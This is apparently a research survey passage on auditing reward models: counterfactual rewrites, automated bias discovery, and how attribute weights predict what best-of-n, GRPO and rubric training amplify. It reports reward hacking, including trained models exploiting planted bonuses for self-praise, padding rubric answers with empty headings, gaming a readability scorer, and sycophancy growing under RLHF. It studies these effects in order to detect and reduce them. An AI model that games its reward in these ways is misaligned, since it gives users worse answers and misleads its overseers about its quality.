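Editing hundreds of responses by hand is slow, so researchers usually ask a language model to do it. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to change one attribute of a response and nothing else, but it also corrected typos. When it does, the difference in reward between the original and the rewrite mixes the effect of the attribute with the effect of the corrections.

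Their remedy is to edit the rewritten response again, changing the attribute back, and compare the two rewrites. They tested this on an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They first added typos to the reviews that did. One such review had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o made it start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. When GPT-4o changed the opening back to a vowel, the typos stayed fixed and the reward stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

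The cancellation is easy to see if the reward is f(W) + g(E), where W is the attribute (1 if present, 0 if absent) and E is everything else that the rewriter may alter. For an original that has the attribute,

original − rewrite = f(1) − f(0) + g(E_original) − g(E_rewritten),

second rewrite − first rewrite = f(1) − f(0) + g(E_rewritten) − g(E_rewritten) = f(1) − f(0).

The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that unintended changes are equally likely in both directions. This would fail if, for example, GPT-4o added errors when making a text more negative but not when making it more positive. The second is that the attribute's effect on the reward doesn't depend on the unintended changes. If a reward model penalises jargon only in badly written answers, a double rewrite may miss the penalty, because both texts being compared are in GPT-4o's tidy prose.

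### RATE against simpler methods

The naive alternative to editing estimates an attribute's effect by subtracting the average reward of existing responses without the attribute from the average reward of those with it. As Reber and colleagues added more typos to reviews that started with a vowel, the naive and single-rewrite estimates of the vowel's effect fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. In another test, they measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's reward while making helpful responses in the data increasingly complex. Although the reward model had not changed, the naive estimate grew as helpfulness and complexity became more correlated, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed nearly constant.

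On ordinary data too, tests of several leading reward models gave much larger effects with the naive method than with RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards long responses may be mainly an artefact of the naive method.

The paper illustrates this with eight randomly chosen examples of length edits and their ArmoRM rewards. One original was an informal answer about video games, written without capital letters. Its reward rose from 0.117 to 0.155 when GPT-4o lengthened it, then fell only to 0.147 when GPT-4o shortened it again, so about four fifths of the gain came from something other than length. Across all eight examples, the longer version scores an average of 0.019 higher when one version is the original, and 0.002 higher when both are rewrites. With so few examples, the second figure is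 indistinguishable from zero.

ArmoRM's developers intended their verbosity correction to produce an effect near zero, even though it gives verbosity a negative weight in their sample output. This comparison of a weight with an edit is only suggestive, because the sample uses a different prompt and verbosity ratings aren't the same as length.

### Comparing the reward model with people

Edited pairs can also show whether people share the reward model's preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewrites to make responses longer, vaguer, more flattering, more list-like or heavier in jargon. For each property, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Four reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs. They disagreed on only about 15% of the list pairs because people liked the lists too, so a large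 edit effect is not in itself a fault.

The models' bias toward jargon was also stronger than their training data would suggest. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response contained it. But when an edit added jargon, the trained models preferred the edited response far more often than people did. A regression on the preference labels can miss such a gap, because the labels alone suggest only a slight preference for jargon.

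### Searching for attributes that nobody listed

All of these tests need someone to name the property first. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang and colleagues automated that step too. For a candidate attribute A, they compute

R(A) = average of (reward with A − reward without A),

J(A) = how often a judge prefers the version with A, counting ties as half.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as the judge in place of a person. An attribute A counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning that the reward model favors it and the judge doesn't.

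For each of 20 prompt topics, a language model reads sampled responses with their rewards and suggests attributes that high-scoring responses share. A program tests these attributes by rewriting responses, keeps those with the best combinations of high R and low J, and requests variations on them. After several rounds, it tests the remaining attributes on new prompts with rewriters from three companies, so that the way one rewriter edits is less likely to explain the result.

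One chain of suggestions began because a sampled response about politics happened to contain a typo:

| Round | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | wider gaps than normal from word to word | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | three spaces wherever one belongs | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, penalised the first two attributes, so a search that stopped there would have missed the model's preference for extra spaces. This preference appeared on most, but not all, conversational topics.

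The full search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On unseen prompts, 10 of them were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. One candidate was a quotation attributed to an official without a source. This led Wang and colleagues to test a broader attribute by having the rewriters add invented details to answers about events that never happened. The additions raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the invented version only 16% of the time.

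A weight table would have no row for triple spaces, because nobody would list them as an attribute. In a model with named attributes, they could still raise the reward by distorting an attribute score. Editing the spacing in a response would reveal this, and the change in each attribute score would show which scorer was affected.

The search can also miss biases. When Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward model, the first round of suggestions was most likely to include the right attribute when a fair share of the sampled responses had it and a fair share did not, so the search could miss rare behaviour. The findings also depend on the topics of the prompts. Skywork-V2-8B strongly preferred lists in answers to how-to questions but not across a broad mix of prompts, much like the invented model in the first example.

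### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian and colleagues scored every token in each vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama models and 256,000 for Gemma models, without a rewriter or a list of attributes. Their method therefore can't miss a one-token answer because of poor sampling.

Asking for the worst thing ever instead of the best did not simply reverse the ranking. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, such as "depends", scored well on both. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After adjusting for how positive or negative a word is, this still held in two of the ten models for the "best" question and in eight for the "worst" question. Word frequency is another property that an auditor would be unlikely to list.

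Some models gave very low scores to names of minority groups, even as answers to a positive question. A low score could just mean that a group's name is an odd answer to that question, so Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with those from a website where users rank people, things and ideas. Among more than 7,000 items, users ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The site's users are not a representative sample, but the gap is very large.

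Exhaustive scoring doesn't isolate a property, because two words differ in many ways. It also isn't feasible for responses of ordinary length, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 16 billion two-token responses.

### Training a model on the results of edits

Testing every explanation by editing is slow, so He and colleagues used the results of past edits to train RewardExplainer, the language model that lists why one response beat another. It first learned to imitate GPT-4o's explanations. It then proposed several behaviours for each pair of responses, and a second language model tested each one with the two edits described earlier. Further training made RewardExplainer more likely to propose behaviours for which both edits had moved the reward in the expected direction.

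These are the shares of proposed behaviours that passed both edits on new pairs, for the version built on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B:

| Reward model | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer before training on edits | RewardExplainer after training on edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

The feedback helped with all three reward models, and the small explainer outperformed GPT-4o, its original teacher. But to pass a test, an edit only has to move the reward in the right direction, by any amount. If an irrelevant edit moves the reward up or down at random, a behaviour that doesn't matter would pass both tests a quarter of the time.

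The explanations also helped repair a reward model. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six suspicious preferences, including ones for padding and needlessly formal language. They added these features to losing responses and retrained the model to keep ranking those responses lower. Its accuracy on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%. The repaired model's score on a general benchmark fell slightly, from 63.5% to 62.2%.

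Language-model judges gave the edits average scores above 9 out of 10, but even a small edit can change more than the attribute it targets. For example, the losing response to a prompt about why cattle can fly was a muddled paragraph that mentioned cattle having wings. To make it more direct, the rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the reward rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The new sentence is direct, but it is also correct and clear, so we can't tell from this edit which of these qualities raised the reward.

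### When an attribute can't change alone

Some attributes may be impossible to edit without changing anything else. Making a response more helpful, for example, requires changing what it says. Reber and colleagues note that different instructions to the rewriter define different attributes. "More helpful" and "more helpful, with additional information" need not have the same effect. Other attributes don't apply to every text. GPT-4o gave a neutral question about folding clothes a negative tone by adding the phrase "annoyingly the same size".

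*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) edits responses along preset attributes to find changes that reverse a reward model's choice, and acknowledges that some pairs of responses may have no such edits.

An auditor may also want related properties to change when one property is edited. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) starts from a diagram of which properties influence which others, then has a language model write new texts that follow it. If such a diagram showed that education affects work experience, a CV with a different education would also get a different work history. RATE instead tries to hold everything else fixed. Adding detail at a constant length tests whether the reward model favors detail itself, while letting the response grow shows how much the model would reward detail as people usually write it.

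### Weights and edits on the same model

No published study appears to have systematically compared a reward model's attribute weights with the effects of editing the same attributes in responses. Reber and colleagues tested ArmoRM, which has named attributes, but did not compare its weights with their results.

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) ran the nearest test, in *CEBaB*. They had workers edit 2,299 restaurant reviews to change the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise, which gave 15,089 texts in all. They trained language models to predict a review's overall star rating, then fitted a logistic regression that imitated each model's output using only the four opinions. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) describes the two stages of this surrogate, in which one network predicts the opinions and a regression turns them into an output.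 A compositional preference model has the same two stages.

Abraham and colleagues checked how well the regression predicted the change in the model's output after a real edit. It did better than several more elaborate explanation methods, but worse overall than a simple baseline that found another review with the opinions the edited review should have and used the model's output for that review. This was also an easy case for the regression, because a worker can criticise the food without mentioning the service, while helpfulness, detail and length are harder to separate. The regression was also fitted to the rating model's outputs, so its coefficients were not the model's own weights.

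It would be simple to compare the two methods directly on Go and colleagues' model with 14 attributes. Researchers could rewrite responses twice for each attribute and compare the total effects with the weights. Toker and colleagues propose a suitable measure, the proportion of pairs of changes for which an explanation correctly identifies the one with the larger effect. Recording all 14 attribute scores before and after each edit would also show why a weight and an effect disagreed.

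The weights make such records more useful. In the list-formatting example, the average effect of +0.12 consists of +0.27 from readability, +0.05 from helpfulness and −0.20 from formatting. If a developer proposed a formatting weight of −0.4, the auditor could calculate from the same four edits that the average effect would fall to −0.08. With an opaque model, the auditor would know only the total and would have to rescore the texts after every change.

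*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also uses edits and weights together, but on single-score reward models. It uses controlled rewrites to help identify which internal numbers correspond to properties such as length and confidence, and a separate term accounts for the changes that all rewrites share. It then adjusts the last layer's weights to reduce the influence of those properties. Across five reward models, average accuracy on a set of difficult pairs rose from 52.5% to 60.8%.

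Weights can also limit how much an attribute affects the reward. If safety scores run from 0 to 1 and safety has a fixed weight of 0.1, no change to a response can move the reward by more than 0.1 through the safety score. This holds even for untested prompts and edits. An auditor of an opaque model can't establish such a limit by editing responses, no matter how many edits they try.

Reading the weights is free once the model exists, but editing responses is not very expensive either. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. Deciding what to edit is harder, and a weight table can help. For example, the Flan-T5 version of Go and colleagues' model has a negative weight on readability, so an auditor could begin by making responses easier to read and checking whether their rewards fall.

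## Do the weights predict what a language model will learn from the reward?

Training on a reward tends to change whatever raises the reward most easily, which may not be the attribute with the largest weight. In the toy model, helpfulness had a standardised weight of 0.8 and length a weight of 0.4. Suppose a language model can learn to write responses three standard deviations longer as easily as responses one standard deviation more helpful. The extra length would then raise the reward by 1.2, and the extra helpfulness would raise it by only 0.8.

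A prediction must therefore take account of both the weights and how the scores vary in the responses that the language model already writes. Best-of-n sampling is the easiest case to work out.

### Best-of-n with normally distributed scores

Suppose the attribute scores r of a language model's responses follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The reward R = λᵀr is then normal too, with variance λᵀΣλ, and the highest of n independent rewards has the expected value

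E[R of the chosen response] = m_n √(λᵀΣλ).

Here m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal numbers, about 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.83 for n = 256. Because the choice depends only on R, each score rises only as far as R predicts it. Among responses with reward R, the average score on attribute c is R (Σλ)_c / (λᵀΣλ). Putting the two together gives

average rise in r_c = m_n (Σλ)_c / √(λᵀΣλ).

The numerator is the pattern from the discussion of correlated attributes, so under these assumptions the result of best-of-n can be predicted from the pattern but not from the weights alone. Each attribute rises by m_n times its correlation with the reward, measured in that attribute's standard deviations.

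In the earlier verbosity example, the helpfulness score is quality plus length (h = s + d) and the verbosity score is length alone (v = d). With n = 16, the formula gives:

| Weights on helpfulness and verbosity | Rise in helpfulness score | Rise in verbosity score | Rise in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 and −1 | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |

Responses become much longer when verbosity has a weight of zero, but with a weight of −1 their average length stays the same and their quality improves more.

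Best-of-n can also increase an attribute even if adding it to a response doesn't change the reward. In the earlier variant where quality and length had a correlation of 0.5, padding a response didn't change its reward. But best-of-16 makes responses about 0.9 standard deviations longer (0.5 × 1.77), because the good responses it selects are usually long.

Training can raise scores in the same proportions as best-of-n. Under the idealised formula given earlier, π_base × exp(βR) / Z, normally distributed scores rise by βΣλ on average. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves, without assuming normal scores, that a version of best-of-n approaches the idealised result of training as n grows. This version chooses at random among the n responses, with better odds for higher rewards.

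The rule also applies to behaviour that has no row in the weight table. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia studied how training changes a model's agreement with a belief stated in the prompt. They prove that the direction of change depends on the covariance between agreement and reward in the starting model's responses. To a first approximation, agreement becomes more common if responses that agree receive higher rewards on average than responses that don't. In their experiments such gaps were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration. An auditor can check for such a gap before training by sampling responses and scoring them.

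### Where the assumptions fail

The formula fails first on rare, extreme values. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that with normal tails, the highest score among n candidates grows roughly in proportion to √(2 log n), so squaring n eventually multiplies that score by only about 1.4. A rare flaw with a large bonus spreads much faster. In the earlier example, best-of-64 raised the share of flawed responses from 0.5% to 27%, whereas the normal formula predicts only 6% if the flaw is worth 5 points and the rest of the reward has a standard deviation of 1.

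Training also changes the responses, so a covariance matrix measured at the start goes out of date. The verbosity weight of −1 cancels the effect of length on helpfulness when the helpfulness scorer gives one extra point per unit of length. If the scorer gives only half a point once responses are already long, each further unit lowers the reward by half a point, and training starts to favour shorter responses. Scores can also reach a ceiling. When every response gets a 10 for relevance, only the other attributes affect which response gets the highest reward.

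A scorer may overrate some responses. Training can make such a response the usual one even if the starting model very rarely wrote it, whereas best-of-n can only select from what the starting model writes. A covariance matrix estimated from a few thousand early samples may not reflect that response at all.

### Best-of-n with compositional preference models

In 2023, Go and colleagues tracked how the attribute scores in their compositional preference models changed under best-of-n sampling. They used Flan-T5-Large, a language model with 780 million parameters, to write 256 responses to each of 100 prompts. As n grew, the scores for detail and for taking the context into account rose more than the score for readability. The context score ended highest and rose faster at larger n.

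They don't say which of their two scorers this describes, but neither weight table fully predicts it. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, context has a much smaller weight than readability. With Flan-T5, context has the largest weight, but readability rose despite its negative weight. The covariance formula is consistent with either result, because most of the scores tend to rise together.

Go and colleagues also tested for over-optimisation, in which a trained reward keeps rising but what it was meant to measure does not. They treated an existing reward model as the truth and used it to label pairs of responses. They then trained new reward models on those labels, selected responses with the new models, and scored the selected responses with both the new model and the reference. These are the rank correlations between the two average scores as n increased:

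| Trained reward model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 scores | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 scores | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Conventional single score | 0.665 | 0.057 |

Choosing from more candidates usually raised the reference reward too for the compositional models, but for the conventional model on SHP, the number of candidates had almost no consistent relation to the reference reward.

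These correlations compare averages at different values of n, so they show whether the two rewards rise together, not whether they agree on individual responses. The gap between trained and reference rewards grew with n for all the models. Go and colleagues also gave the GPT-3.5 version an easier test, running it only up to n = 16.

In another experiment, they trained two copies of each kind of reward model on separate halves of the data. When one copy selected the best of n responses, the other copy's scores stayed much closer to the first's for compositional models than for conventional ones, even at n = 256. This supports their expectation that a small aggregator would learn fewer accidental patterns from the training data. But both copies of a compositional model use the same scorer, so both would overrate a response that the scorer overrates. The experiments also tested the scorers only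 weakly, because nobody had trained Flan-T5-Large to get high scores from them.

### The same weight can have very different effects

Studies from 2025 and 2026 trained language models on several weighted rewards. Most used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the language model writes a group of responses to one prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

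Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out how strongly each reward influences this signal. If σ_i is the standard deviation of reward i, X_i the sum of its covariances with the other rewards, and σ the standard deviation of the total, the correlation between reward i and the signal is

(σ_i² + X_i) / (σ σ_i).

This is the same correlation with the total reward that determined the rise under best-of-n. If two uncorrelated rewards have equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the training signal are 0.20 and 0.98.

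Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, using a reward that added an accuracy score and a readability score with equal weight. Readability varied more, so it had more effect on training. For a small Llama model, average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. One of its translations was in English, and the Japanese readability scorer gave it 0.99. When they standardised each reward separately before adding them, accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.66 and readability from 0.67 to 0.69. An auditor should check for this step because it divides each weight by the spread of its score within the group, so training no longer uses the weights in the table.

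How hard each reward is to earn matters as well as its spread. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained models on mathematics problems with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly every length point within about 100 steps, while its correctness dipped. For a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard test by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that share.

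Changing the formula worked better than changing the weight. When Liu and colleagues gave the length point only to correct answers, accuracy on the hard test rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO, and the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. Under this formula, lowering the weight on length loosened the limit steadily. A developer therefore can't assume that editing a weight will change behaviour proportionally. Sodhi and colleagues leave open whether edits to ARGO's rubrics would carry over to trained models.

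The clearest test of what a weight predicts comes from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They deliberately added a flaw to the reward:

reward = ordinary judge's score + α × bonus.

The bonus was 1 if a response had some irrelevant property, such as praising itself, and 0 otherwise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately on eight combinations of data set and property, all with α = 0.5. In two of the eight, the model never learned to exploit the bonus. The other six differed widely in when exploitation began:

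| Training data | Rewarded property | Odds ratio with task success | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| health questions | blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| health questions | particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| instruction following | particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| instruction following | a set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| health questions | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| instruction following | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

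The odds ratio is calculated from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, and is above 1 if the property was more common in successful responses. Properties associated with success tended to spread sooner, as the covariance rule suggests. If a share p of responses has the property, the covariance between the bonus and the total reward equals the covariance between the bonus and the judge's score, plus α p(1 − p). This last term is tiny when the property is rare, so the weight has little influence at first.

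A larger α made exploitation start earlier but hardly affected how fast it spread afterwards. For the set format, the share of high-scoring responses that used it took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 1, probably because the model had difficulty producing the format. It succeeded only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other properties. Exploitation could still lower performance when it started late. On the health benchmark, the model rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1, below its score before training (42.8) and well below the 47.4 it reached without the bonus.

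### Training on weighted rubrics

Rubric-based training uses weighted checklists like those described earlier, with a separate list of criteria for each prompt. The weights come with the rubric rather than from fitting them to preference labels.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak scorer (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they took the criteria for which the scorer had just begun to give credit and calculated the share, by weight, that three stronger models unanimously rejected. With the weak scorer, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong scorer, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Typical errors were giving full credit for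 meeting half of a two-part criterion, or accepting a claim that the response only implied.

The strong scorer didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics put about 90% of their weight on including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and about 9% on avoiding something or being correct. During medical training with the strong scorer, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they had no rubric. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

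Here the weights, summed by type, predicted what would rise but were much less useful for predicting what would fall, since the rubrics gave little weight to errors and padding. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once and describe the link to the rubrics' structure as correlational.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar split over time. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the scorer, then tested it on a different set of medical prompts. Its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%, but its score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Responses from late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met the criteria about structure but contained little information.

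To counter this, Yang and colleagues left out a random part of each rubric at every training step. Before GRPO standardises the rewards, this changes only the overall size of the expected training signal, so on average the criteria keep their relative weights. The trained models still differed. With about half of the criteria left out, the stronger judge's average score late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical prompts and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science prompts. Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut aimed at one criterion no longer earns reward at every step. Each condition had only one run, so the small medical difference could be partly luck, but the direction was similar for most of the smaller models.

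Overlapping criteria weakened the remedy, much as overlapping attributes make weights hard to interpret. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Leaving out similar criteria together improved the results further. Yang and colleagues also tried an existing method that shifts weight towards the criteria on which a group's responses differ most. On medical prompts it scored 27.0%, slightly worse than keeping the weights unchanged.
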